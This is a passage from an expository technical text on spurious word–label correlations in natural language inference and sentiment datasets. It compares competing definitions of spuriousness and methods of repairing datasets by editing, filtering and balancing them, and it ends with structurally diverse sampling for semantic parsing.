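Gardner and colleagues tested every word in SNLI against a baseline of one-third, because the dataset has three labels. Gururangan and colleagues had earlier ranked words by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of p̂(y | x_i) / p̂(y). Since SNLI has equal numbers of each label, this ranks words only by the share of their examples that have a given label. A word that occurs once, in a contradiction, gets the top score, so researchers using this measure need an arbitrary cut-off to exclude rare words.

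The z-score takes the number of occurrences into account. In the third of SNLI that Proebsting and Poliak used, "Nobody" occurred 592 times, with 93% of uses in contradictions, and "sleeping" occurred 1,747 times, with 84%. Pointwise mutual information ranks "Nobody" first. The z-scores implied by these counts are about 31 for "Nobody" and 45 for "sleeping", so the evidence of bias is stronger for "sleeping" even though a smaller share of its uses are in contradictions.

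The test flagged many more words than expected from the older measure. "For" and "to" had the highest scores for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment. These words are very common but lean only slightly towards one label. A word that occurs 100,000 times would fail the test if one label's share of those occurrences were 34.1% instead of 33.3%. A high z-score is therefore strong evidence that some bias exists, but the bias may be too slight to help a model much.

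A second dataset shows a different limit of the test. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" belongs to the verb, while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" belongs to the noun. Gardner and colleagues tested whether the combination of verb and preposition predicts which one the phrase belongs to. Some combinations did so almost perfectly. With "have" and "of", for example, the phrase nearly always belongs to the noun. In a footnote, they say that some of these correlations are not artifacts, because English grammar almost determines the answer. This is a sensible exception to the claim that all simple correlations are spurious, but they needed their knowledge of English to make it, because the statistics for "have" and "of" look just like those for "Nobody".

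### Do models pick up the flagged words?

Gardner and colleagues next tested whether trained models respond to single words. They used ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, trained on SNLI, and RoBERTa trained on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI. They assigned each word that occurred at least 20 times to the label with which it had the highest z-score. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. They gave the model each word alone, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the probability that the model gave to the word's label.

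On SNLI, the predicted probability of entailment was 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones. The difference was 7.9 points for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. On RTE, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to RTE's size, which fits their theory, although the models used for the two datasets also differed.

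They caution that one-word inputs are very unnatural and that a model may treat the same word differently inside a sentence. They chose such inputs because swapping words in real sentences would have produced mostly nonsense.

More recently, *UNMASK* used a statistical search to pick out ten suspicious features in MultiNLI, then used interventions to test whether trained models relied on them. BERT and RoBERTa both relied on six of the ten, and BERT alone relied on three more. The largest effects, 11 to 15 percentage points, came from word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. Negation in the hypothesis pushed models towards predicting "contradiction".

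### Correlations that change from one source to another

A different approach compares several sources of data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls a correlation spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one collection of photographs stand in green pastures, and 90% in a collection from another country. Cows look the same in both collections, but the strength of the link between cows and grass varies, which suggests that the link depends on where the pictures came from.

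Formally, they look for a way of describing the inputs such that a single classifier is the best possible one in every source, or "environment". For the usual measures of error, this means that items with the same description have the same average label everywhere. A small example shows why ordinary training doesn't find such descriptions. Let Y be the quantity to predict, X₁ its cause and X₂ its effect:

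Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = Y + noise

X₁ and the noise in Y have the same variance, σ², which differs between environments, while the noise in X₂ always has a variance of 1.

| Inputs used | Best weights when σ² = 10 | Best weights when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the rule that predicts Y from its cause is the same in both environments, but a model trained on the pooled data will put most of its weight on X₂, which tracks Y more closely. In a new environment where something else sets X₂, that model can be wrong by any amount.

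Arjovsky and colleagues argue that randomly shuffling data hides such differences. The MNIST digits came from different writers working in different conditions, and the benchmark's makers deliberately mixed them, so nobody can tell from the mixed data which patterns held for every writer.

By this standard, the link between negation and contradiction in SNLI looks spurious. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) describes inference examples made by turning questions and answers about films into statements. The non-entailed statements came from wrong answers picked at random, so no annotator had to think up a contradiction, and negation words did not stand out in those statements. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) likewise treats the correlation as a product of crowdsourcing that is absent from more natural text. However,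 the film data has only about 2,000 examples, and the analysis covered only the words with the highest pointwise mutual information. The table of thresholds above shows that a mild bias could easily go unnoticed in a sample of that size.

"Amazing" does better, since it predicts a positive review in almost any collection. But it still fails the formal condition, because sarcasm and negation are more common in some collections than in others, so the share of positive reviews among those containing "amazing" will vary too. A rule that stays constant has to account for the rest of the sentence.

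Whether a correlation counts as spurious also depends on which environments a researcher compares. Bell and Wang observe that papers rarely specify these environments, and that no correlation would hold in every conceivable dataset.

### What happens when the word changes

The causal approach is to change one part of an example, leave the rest alone, and look at the effect. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews if the reviewers like pizza. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses this example to argue that the two correlations do not have the same status. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. It is also much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as criticism.

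Eisenstein then uses a toy grammar to show that the competency condition and the causal test can disagree in both directions. Each sentence has a subject, a verb phrase that may be negated ("is" or "isn't"), and a favourable or unfavourable adjective. If 60% of the reviews about pizza are positive, "pizza" fails the competency condition even though changing it never changes the label.

The verb and the adjective can show the opposite pattern. Suppose there are equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Each positive review reads either "is delicious" or "isn't disappointing", and each negative review reads either "is disappointing" or "isn't delicious".

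| Positive reviews without negation | Negative reviews without negation | Share positive, given a negation | Share positive, given a favourable adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Only the last row meets the competency condition for both words, and it requires reviewers to negate half their sentences. Yet in all three rows, adding or removing the negation flips the label, and so does reversing the adjective. The first two rows therefore fail the condition without containing anything that should be called bias. Eisenstein concludes that researchers should focus on features that correlate with the label even though changing them would not affect it. Finding those features requires knowledge of the task, because word counts can't show whether changing a word would change the label.

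Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn the same idea into a requirement on models. An analyst names some property Z that should not matter, and a model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

where X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had had the value z. The analyst's choice of Z decides the verdict. For a model that predicts whether a review is positive, "amazing" is part of what matters. But suppose the model predicts how many readers will vote a review helpful. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should arguably make no difference, and then a reliance on "amazing" is a fault. Even here Veitch and colleagues see room for doubt, since an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more useful review.

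They trace the unwanted associations to two sources. One is a common cause, such as product type. People who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothing, and book buyers may also be more likely to mark reviews as helpful. The other is selection, as when a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews and the only horror films that reach that number are excellent. Adding more films under the same rule would keep the association between genre and rating. The rejection model is also a case of selection, because whether an example gets into the dataset depends on both its wording and its label.

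Nobody can observe the same review with a different Z, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that can be checked in ordinary data. Which condition applies depends on how the data arose. If the text causes the label, as with helpfulness votes, and the association between Z and the label comes from a common cause, the model's predictions should be independent of Z. If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's star rating shapes the wording, the predictions should be independent of Z among items with the same label. In general, a useful model cannot meet both conditions, so two datasets with identical statistics could need different corrections.

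### Necessary but not sufficient

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate two things that a causal test can measure:

- The probability of necessity concerns examples that have both the feature and the label. It is the chance that the label would change if another word that fits the sentence took the feature's place.
- The probability of sufficiency concerns examples that have neither. It is the chance that putting the feature in would produce the label.

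The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are both averages over contexts. In sentiment analysis, the film title "Titanic" scores close to zero on both, despite occasional exceptions such as "on a similar level as Titanic". "Not" has a high probability of necessity for contradiction, because removing it from a hypothesis such as "The differential will not grow" usually undoes the contradiction. Its probability of sufficiency is low, because most sentences that contain "not" do not contradict the premise.

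Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. "Titanic" and "not" are both spurious by this definition. A model should ignore "Titanic", but it needs "not" to do the task and goes wrong by relying on "not" alone. They acknowledge that, taken strictly, their definition makes almost every feature in language spurious to some degree, because context can modify nearly anything.

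The table shows how each definition treats the three words. "Titanic" and "amazing" are cues to a positive review, and "not" is a cue to contradiction.

| Definition | "Titanic" | "Amazing" | "Not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competency (Gardner and colleagues) | Spurious if it correlates at all | Spurious | Spurious |
| Stability across sources (Arjovsky and colleagues) | Spurious if the link varies | Mostly stable, but fails the strict condition | Spurious, on limited evidence |
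| Effect of changing the word (Eisenstein) | Spurious | Legitimate | Legitimate, apart from annotators' habits |
| One minus sufficiency (Joshi and colleagues) | Spurious and irrelevant | Spurious to a small degree | Spurious but necessary |

The definitions agree on "Titanic" if its correlation varies between sources. They disagree about "amazing" because Gardner and colleagues are judging a test, while Eisenstein is judging which cues a model should be free to use. A test designer who wants to see whether a model can manage without a cue has good reason to remove it, even if a sensible reader would use it.

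"Not" is the hardest case because its correlation with contradiction in SNLI has two causes. Negation produces contradictions, and crowd workers also tended to use it when they had to write one. Joshi and colleagues point out that the two processes often operate together. The word's share of contradictions in SNLI combines both effects, and no count within SNLI can separate them. Comparing SNLI with data collected in another way gives some idea of how much the workers' habit contributed.

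The distinction between irrelevant and necessary features also affects how to test a model. For "Titanic", an evaluator can swap in another title and check that the answer stays the same. For "not" or word overlap, changing the feature should often change the answer, so the evaluator has to keep the feature and change something else, which introduces new difficulties. HANS does this for word overlap, and its rule-breaking items use constructions, such as passives, that are rare in MultiNLI. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with ordinary MultiNLI items whose answer is not "entailment" even though more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise.

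| Model trained on MultiNLI | HANS, answer is not entailment | MultiNLI with high overlap, answer is not entailment |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

Overlap misleads BERT on the HANS sentences, but both models get most of the MultiNLI items right, which also have high overlap. Some of their errors on HANS probably come from unfamiliar grammar, and the HANS score alone overstates how much they depend on overlap in ordinary text.

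## Can a dataset be repaired by editing, filtering or balancing it?

When dataset makers find that the word "nobody" predicts the label, they can rewrite the examples that contain it, discard some of them, or add examples where it appears with a different label. Researchers have tried all three repairs, mostly on SNLI.

### Editing examples so that the label changes

A local edit is a small change to an existing example, after which a person labels the result. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets, in which researchers edit test items this way, usually so that the right answer changes. They score models by consistency, the share of pairs in which a model gets both the original and the edited item right. When the right answer changes, a model that answers from a cue present in both versions can get at most one of them right.

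Counterfactual augmentation trains models on similar edits. *PairCFR* (2024) describes two hand-edited collections, the first containing 2,440 IMDb film reviews with one edited version each and the second containing 2,266 SNLI pairs with four each.

Gardner and colleagues give a reason such pairs might help. Two texts in a random sample almost never differ by a single word, so the sample gives little evidence of how often changing one word changes the answer. Learning algorithms tend to produce simple rules, and these are often rules whose answer seldom changes when one word does. Edited pairs are evidence against such rules because they contain small changes that alter the label.

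### When do edits remove a bias?

Edited examples can have word–label correlations of their own. Gardner and colleagues study this with their rejection model, where r is the probability that the collector rejected a negative example containing the word. An editor then picks examples at random, changes them and labels the results. Two probabilities matter, both measured among edited examples that contain the word:

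- e is the probability that the edit put the word there.
- s, the edit sensitivity, is the probability that the edit changed the label.

If the word was already there, the original example was positive with probability 1 / (2 − r). If the editor inserted it, the probability was one half, because examples without the word are unbiased in this model. The probability that the original was positive is therefore

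q = (1 − e) / (2 − r) + e / 2

The edit keeps the label with probability 1 − s and reverses it with probability s, so the edited example is positive with probability q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s. Subtracting one half and rearranging gives

(share after editing − 0.5) = (share before editing − 0.5) × (1 − e) × (1 − 2s)

According to the paper's Proposition 1, the bias disappears only if one of the three factors is zero, meaning the original data was unbiased, e = 1, or s = ½. Unbiased data needs no repair. Setting e = 1 would require editors to insert every word into every example that lacks it, which makes no sense for language. That leaves s = ½, where edits change the label half the time.

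The proposition describes only the edited examples, but people who augment a dataset usually train on the originals too. The table applies the formula to a word with r = 0.2 that the editor always leaves in place (e = 0).

| Edits that change the label (s) | Share positive, edited examples only | Share positive, originals and edits together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| 25% | 0.528 | 0.542 |
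| 50% | 0.500 | 0.528 |
| 100% | 0.444 | 0.500 |

If editors always change the label, the edited examples have the opposite bias to the originals, and the two biases cancel when the examples are combined. The best sensitivity (how often an edit changes the label) is therefore different for a combined training set than for the edits alone.

All of this assumes that a word's presence, the chance that an edit touches it and the chance that the label changes are independent. Gardner and colleagues say that no human editing of language will meet this assumption, and that edits that violate it can add bias to an unbiased dataset. They offer the result as a guideline for monitoring editors.

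They then compared two contrast sets. In BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a paragraph, many words in the original questions were biased towards one answer. The median edit sensitivity was 0.429, close to one half, and almost no word in the edited questions had a statistically significant bias. In the IMDb reviews, editors changed the label every time, and the words in the edited reviews were about as biased as those in the originals.

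For IMDb, the formula instead predicts that words left in place should show the opposite bias. The independence assumption probably failed, since an editor may replace "amazing" with "awful" to make a positive review negative, and do the reverse to make a negative review positive. "Amazing" then appears in positive reviews after editing, as it did before. The comparison is weak evidence for aiming at one half because it covers only two datasets, which also differ in task.

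### Do edited examples make better training data?

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared edited data with an equal amount of ordinary data. They trained RoBERTa on about 8,300 examples from the edited SNLI collection, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, or on only the 1,700 original examples that the edited set was built from. On MultiNLI, whose texts come from other sources, models trained on the edited set did no better than models trained on the same amount of ordinary data, but they did better than models trained on the 1,700 originals.

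On most sets of specially difficult items, models trained on edited and ordinary data again performed similarly. The exception was a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the right answer. Models trained on the edited set did worse on this test than models trained on either of the other two training sets. Huang and colleagues suspect that the editors strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, but they did not test this.

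Small edits also repeat most of the original wording. The edited set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. Huang and colleagues assume that a crowd worker takes about as long to edit an example as to write a new one. If so, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data. The researchers still recommend edited examples for tests. Expert writers spent one to three minutes per example on most contrast sets, which is practical for a thousand test items.

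Later work supports the concern about repeated wording. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely, though the rewrites still had to stay fairly close to the originals. Sentiment classifiers trained on these rewrites did better on unfamiliar data than those trained on minimal edits. *CoBA* (2025) also drops the requirement of minimal changes. It uses a language model to break a text into short subject–relation–object statements, then uses these to write examples that counter several biases at once.

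Language models make editing a dataset easier, but a rewrite may change more than intended. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) addresses this problem in training data for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. It uses a language model to improve or worsen an answer in one respect, such as accuracy, but this may also change other properties, such as length. The method therefore adds pairs of answers labelled as ties, many of them made by placing two answers next to a question that neither addresses. The reward model should learn from these ties that the unintended differences don't matter.

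Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used a language model to edit SNLI examples. He chose the 20 two-word phrases most typical of particular labels, such as "nobody is". The language model rewrote the premise to change the label, leaving the hypothesis the same, and he kept only rewrites that passed the check of every model on a panel. This is the last row of the table above, where the edits cancel the originals. He trained a small model, ELECTRA, on 14,631 originals and their edited versions, mixed with an equal number of ordinary examples redrawn for each pass through the data.

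Consistency on 468 test pairs rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while accuracy on ordinary SNLI items fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. The same procedure produced the training and test pairs, so the model may partly have learned the style of the rewrites. The phrase "nobody is", which always meant contradiction in the original data, also remains a cue, though a weaker one. Since the procedure turns contradictions into entailments, the phrase now appears equally often with those two labels and still never with "neutral".

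### Filtering out the predictable examples

Filtering does not require anyone to identify the cue. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a method called AFLite while building a set of commonsense problems, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it on several other datasets. It works as follows:

1. Train a neural network on a small part of the data and set that part aside for good. Use the network to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers. WinoGrande gave up 6,000 of its 53,000 examples in this step.
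2. Split the remaining examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one side of the split and predict the labels on the other.
3. Give each example a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Remove a batch of the examples with the highest scores, then return to step 2. Stop when too few examples score above a chosen threshold, or when the dataset reaches its minimum size.

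Le Bras and colleagues reduced SNLI from 550,000 training examples to 182,000 and trained RoBERTa on the smaller set. The table shows the model's accuracy on HANS items where the named rule gives the wrong answer.

| HANS rule | All 550,000 examples | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| Subsequence | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| Constituent | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |

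Models trained on the filtered data did better than those trained on the full dataset, despite using only a third of the examples, although results varied a lot between training runs. Differences on other tests were small, and accuracy fell from 72.6% to 69.9% on one test set about who does what to whom in a sentence.

Filtering did not have the same benefit for images. Le Bras and colleagues used a filter to select 40% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then trained an image classifier on that subset and tested it on unusual pictures. It got 10.4% of them right, compared with 8.5% after training on a random 40% and 20.6% after training on everything. The filtered subset was better than a random one of the same size, but discarding the other 60% of the images lowered accuracy by more than the better selection raised it.

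They also used a stricter filter to turn SNLI into a harder benchmark. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, and a version that saw only the hypothesis fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. Guessing would give about 33%, so the filter weakened the cues in the hypothesis but did not remove them. Reading the premise added 14.1 points to RoBERTa's accuracy after filtering, down from 20.6 before. Human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8%.

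AFLite removes predictable examples, whether they are predictable because they contain a cue or because the network has learned the task. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that it may discard examples that are simply easy. The 30-point drop in RoBERTa's score therefore isn't a reliable measure of how much cues had inflated it.

### Keeping the examples on which a model wavers

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, choose examples by tracking a model's predictions during training. After each pass through the training data, they record the probability that the model gives to each example's correct label. An example's confidence is the average of these probabilities over all passes, and its variability is their standard deviation.

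Suppose the four recorded probabilities for one example are 0.3, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. Its confidence is 0.6 and its variability is about 0.25. An example that stays at 0.95 has a variability of zero. Swayamdipta and colleagues call examples with high variability "ambiguous", meaning that the model's probabilities for them fluctuate, whether or not people would find them ambiguous.

RoBERTa was trained on the most ambiguous third of each dataset. The out-of-distribution tests in the table use data collected separately from the training set.

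| Training dataset and test | Full dataset | Random third | Most ambiguous third |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, ordinary test | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.2% |
| SNLI, out-of-distribution | 61.8% | 60.4% | 63.5% |
| WinoGrande, ordinary test | 79.7% | 73.3% | 78.7% |
| WinoGrande, out-of-distribution | 86.0% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

The gains over the full dataset are modest, and finding the ambiguous examples requires training on the full dataset first. A model trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande performed at chance, while one trained on a random 17% learned something. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous examples with easy ones fixed the problem.

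Another drawback of choosing examples with consistently low confidence is that many of them are mislabelled. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a classifier to spot mislabelled examples by their low confidence, then checked a sample by hand. Of the SNLI examples the classifier flagged, 76% were mislabelled or unclear to people, compared with 4% of those it didn't flag.

After equalising the number of examples per label, Gardner and colleagues found far fewer words with a significant bias in the ambiguous SNLI examples than in a random sample of the same size. The reduction included mild biases as well as extreme ones, which suggests that variability detects cues nobody has listed.

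Filtering can discard a whole example because of a single word. A filter that targets the bias of "nobody" in SNLI, for example, could remove almost every use of the word, leaving the model little chance to learn what it means. One response is to generate new examples before filtering. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) did this for SNLI and MultiNLI, and models trained on the resulting datasets did better across a large set of bias tests than models trained on the originals.

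### More annotators, extra copies and group weights

Hiring more annotators does not remove the habits they share. Gardner and colleagues suggest reducing these habits by prompting annotators with pictures instead of text, or by giving them random words to include.

Up-sampling adds copies of examples that go against a cue. In the course project *No More Distractions*, Chen (2024) did this for ten biased words in SNLI, which enlarged the training set by about 9%. Accuracy on the ordinary test rose from 89.15% to 89.67%. Balancing the words probably did not cause this gain, because accuracy on items that contain them rose by only 0.29 points, less than on the rest. The gain may be chance variation between training runs. Results for single words show the expected trade-off. On items with "outdoors", for example, accuracy fell from 98% to 91% where the label was the usual one and rose from 83%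 to 91% where it was not.

Other methods keep the data unchanged but adjust how much each example counts in training. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) describes some that give less weight to examples that a model could solve using a known cue. The researcher must know the cue in advance and be able to tell which examples contain it. Reducing a model's reliance on one cue can also increase its reliance on others.

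### Can balancing go far enough without going too far?

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that no amount of balancing can solve the problem, and they count filtering as a form of balancing. Their first example is a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' competency condition. A model can still memorise the four word pairs, and "very good" will then mislead it in "not very good". Removing this cue means balancing word pairs too, which would require a second copy of each phrase with the opposite label and leave nothing to learn. In general, if the longest text in a dataset has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words removes all information about the label.

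Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove every spurious correlation while keeping enough of the signal. They doubt that such balancing would be desirable anyway, because people rely on default assumptions when they lack context. Someone who hears that a friend received a gift will assume the friend is pleased, though this isn't always true. A model trained on data with no such regularities would have no defaults. The exception is social stereotypes, which they want to keep out of models.

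Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race between datasets and models. The makers of HellaSwag, a commonsense test, filtered out items that existing models found easy. The first models scored 47% on it, and later ones reached 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky interpret such rises as larger models finding subtler cues. The scores alone don't establish this, since models that had become better at the task itself would also score higher.

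The best reply to the impossibility argument comes from Eisenstein, whose paper appeared at about the same time. The argument applies if every correlation between a feature and the label has to be removed. Under Eisenstein's causal test, a dataset maker could balance the names of actors in film reviews, since changing them shouldn't change the sentiment, without also balancing "very good". The test doesn't settle what to do about negation in SNLI, which Joshi and colleagues classify as both spurious and necessary.

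Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can help models generalise, so the dispute is mainly about whether to keep pursuing it. Their alternatives include adding more negation, sarcasm and metaphor to training data, and letting models decline to answer. When they gave RoBERTa a sentence whose writer was greatly surprised that a film had differed from expectations, it called the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence, although nothing indicated whether the surprise was pleasant. They also suggest giving capable models a few examples instead of fine-tuning them (training them further) on a large dataset for one task.

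### What still holds for newer models

Stacey and colleagues provide some evidence on that last suggestion. They fine-tuned commercial language models on 10,000 SNLI examples and tested them on other inference datasets, which they divided into harder and easier groups.

| Model | SNLI | Harder datasets | Easier datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, before fine-tuning | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
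| GPT-4o-mini, after | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, before | 82.4% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, after | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |

Models fine-tuned on SNLI still learn patterns that fail on harder data, though newer models start from a better position. DeBERTa-large, an older model related to BERT, averaged only 48.4% on the harder datasets after training on all of SNLI.

Stacey and colleagues then replaced up to 15% of the 10,000 examples. Favouring more complex examples improved accuracy on the harder datasets, consistent with the earlier finding that the choice of examples matters as well as their number. But substituting examples that the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini had got wrong left accuracy on the harder datasets about the same (59.4%) and lowered it on the easier ones to 78.6%. Wrong labels among those examples are a likely cause, given what Swayamdipta and colleagues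 found.

Examples written by a language model were often too simple, so they helped mainly on the easier datasets. Asking the model for longer premises, and for hypotheses that depended on several parts of them, improved results on both the easier and the harder datasets. This is consistent with the older finding that near-copies add little. These results may not apply to current systems, because GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now well behind the strongest models, and Chen and Román Jaimes used much smaller ones.

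### Why these repairs suit labels better than programs

These methods were designed for tasks with a handful of labels. To find that the word "sleeping" is correlated with the label "contradiction", a researcher needs many examples of each label. In semantic parsing, the label is a whole program, and many programs occur only once or twice. Balancing also has no sensible target, since the word "dogs" ought to predict `Dog` in the program.

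The formula for edits has a similar problem. Edits can cancel a bias when there are two labels because changing a label always gives the opposite one. But when the labels are programs, a changed label could be any of thousands of others. Almost any edit to the meaning of "number of black dogs" changes its program, and the editor has to write the new program instead of choosing it from a list.

Le Bras and colleagues define AFLite for classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels. Such a classifier can't predict a program that is missing from its training examples, so every program that occurs only once would get a predictability score of zero, whatever cues it contained. Variability is easier to adapt, because a parser gives a probability to the correct program. But one number for the whole program doesn't show which part caused the difficulty, and discarding an example could remove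 the only occurrence of some other part.

Up-sampling fails where the correlation is strongest. If `ratingValue` and `numberOfPages` always occur together, there is no example with only one of them to copy. Even 100 different program parts form 4,950 possible pairs, too many for editors to check one at a time. Breaking up such pairs requires programs that combine the parts in other ways, which structurally diverse sampling is meant to select.

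## How does structurally diverse sampling choose examples?

Structurally diverse sampling starts with a large set of sentence–program pairs, called the instance pool, and a training budget, which is the maximum number of pairs to train on. It fills the budget with pairs whose programs vary in structure. Unlike AFLite or dataset cartography, it does not need a trained model to score the examples. It uses only the programs in the pool, not the sentences or the test set.

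A random sample would roughly keep the pool's proportions, and most pools are very repetitive. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli et al., 2019) lists the number of query patterns in several datasets, counting two queries as the same pattern if they differ only in the names and properties they mention. WikiSQL has 80,654 questions about tables but only 488 patterns, or about 165 questions per pattern. ATIS has 5,280 questions about flights and 751 patterns.

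### Why vary the structure?

Oren and colleagues conjecture that a parser is less likely to treat pairs such as `ratingValue` and `numberOfPages` as a unit if it is trained on many different structures, with each part appearing in several contexts.

A parser can also fail because its training data never put two parts together. Keysers and colleagues built CFQ, a dataset of computer-generated questions about films, people and companies, and trained three kinds of neural network on a portion of it that lacked many combinations. All three got this question wrong in every training run: "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", where M0 and M1 stand for films. The networks' query checked whether the person had directed both films and edited M0, but not whether the person had edited M1. The training data had 1,432 questions of this kind with two verbs and 909 with two objects, but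 none with both. Keysers and colleagues suggest this may be why the networks failed.

### Sampling templates evenly

The simplest way to vary structure is to treat every template equally, however many examples it has. Oren and colleagues call their version uniform abstract template sampling, or UAT. Their templates are coarser than those described earlier, because they replace not only values but also tables, properties, operators and functions with general symbols. For example, a request for hotels that allow pets has the program

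`( @Hotel ) filter petsAllowed:Boolean == true`

and the template

`( @table ) filter property:type op entity`

A request for books in ebook format has the same template. Oren and colleagues chose this level of abstraction because their early experiments suggested that replacing only the values would not make the compositional test hard enough. Their pool of 5.8 million computer-generated training examples contains 251 templates.

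UAT first draws a template, then draws one of its examples at random. The probability of drawing a particular pair, with sentence x and program z, is

q_α(x, z) = [p(T)^α / Σ p(T′)^α] × 1 / c(T)

Here T is the program's template, c(T) is the number of examples in the pool with that template, and p(T) is c(T) divided by the size of the pool. The sum runs over all the templates. The researcher chooses the exponent α, a number from 0 to 1. At α = 1, every example has the same chance of being chosen, so UAT is ordinary random sampling. At α = 0, every template has the same chance instead, and values in between give a compromise between the two.

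Suppose a pool of 1,000 examples covers three templates, with 900, 90 and 10 examples respectively. The table shows the probability that the first draw comes from each template.

| Template | Examples in the pool | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| B | 90 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| C | 10 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

For α = 0.5, the template probabilities are the square roots of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 (about 0.949, 0.3 and 0.1), each divided by their sum, 1.349. At α = 0, a given example of template C is 90 times as likely to be drawn first as a given example of template A, because each template has a one-third chance, which is split among 10 examples for C and 900 for A.

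These probabilities change during sampling because UAT never draws the same example twice and drops a template once its examples run out. At α = 0, a sample of 30 would have about 10 examples of each template. A sample of 300 could include at most 10 examples of template C and 90 of template B, so at least 200 would come from template A. Oren and colleagues also found that the mix of templates became less even as their samples grew.

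### Spreading out the pieces

UAT treats all templates as equally different. Two templates that differ by a single operator count as two structures, just like two with almost nothing in common. Oren and colleagues' other method, compound maximum entropy (CMaxEnt), therefore tries to vary the pieces inside the programs.

Structurally diverse sampling adapts the idea of atoms and compounds from Keysers and colleagues. An atom is a single node of the program's tree. A compound is a piece of the tree that spans at most two parent–child steps from top to bottom and includes at least one leaf, a node with nothing below it. The method first blanks out specific values, so "Tokyo" and "Paris" do not produce different compounds.

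CMaxEnt measures variety by entropy, which is higher when a sample contains more kinds of compound and when they occur more evenly:

H(C) = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of compound c among the compounds in the sample, after a weighting explained below. With logarithms to base 2, two equally common compounds give an entropy of 1, a 90–10 split gives 0.47, and four equally common compounds give 2. The entropy of the atoms, H(A), has the same form. The goal is to find the sample with the highest H(C) + H(A).

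Finding the best sample is computationally hard, because the number of possible samples is enormous. Oren and colleagues use a greedy approximation, which makes the best available choice at each step and never revises it:

1. Start with an empty sample.
2. For each program in the pool, with its values blanked out, work out what H(C) + H(A) would be if the sample included it.
3. Choose the program that gives the highest total and add one of the examples that match it.
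4. Return to step 2 until the sample reaches the required size.

In a simple case that ignores atoms, each candidate program would add one compound to the sample. The sample already contains one compound three times and another once, so its entropy is 0.81. Adding the common compound again would lower the entropy to 0.72, and adding the rarer one would raise it to 0.97. Adding a new compound would raise it the most, to 1.37, so the procedure would choose that one.

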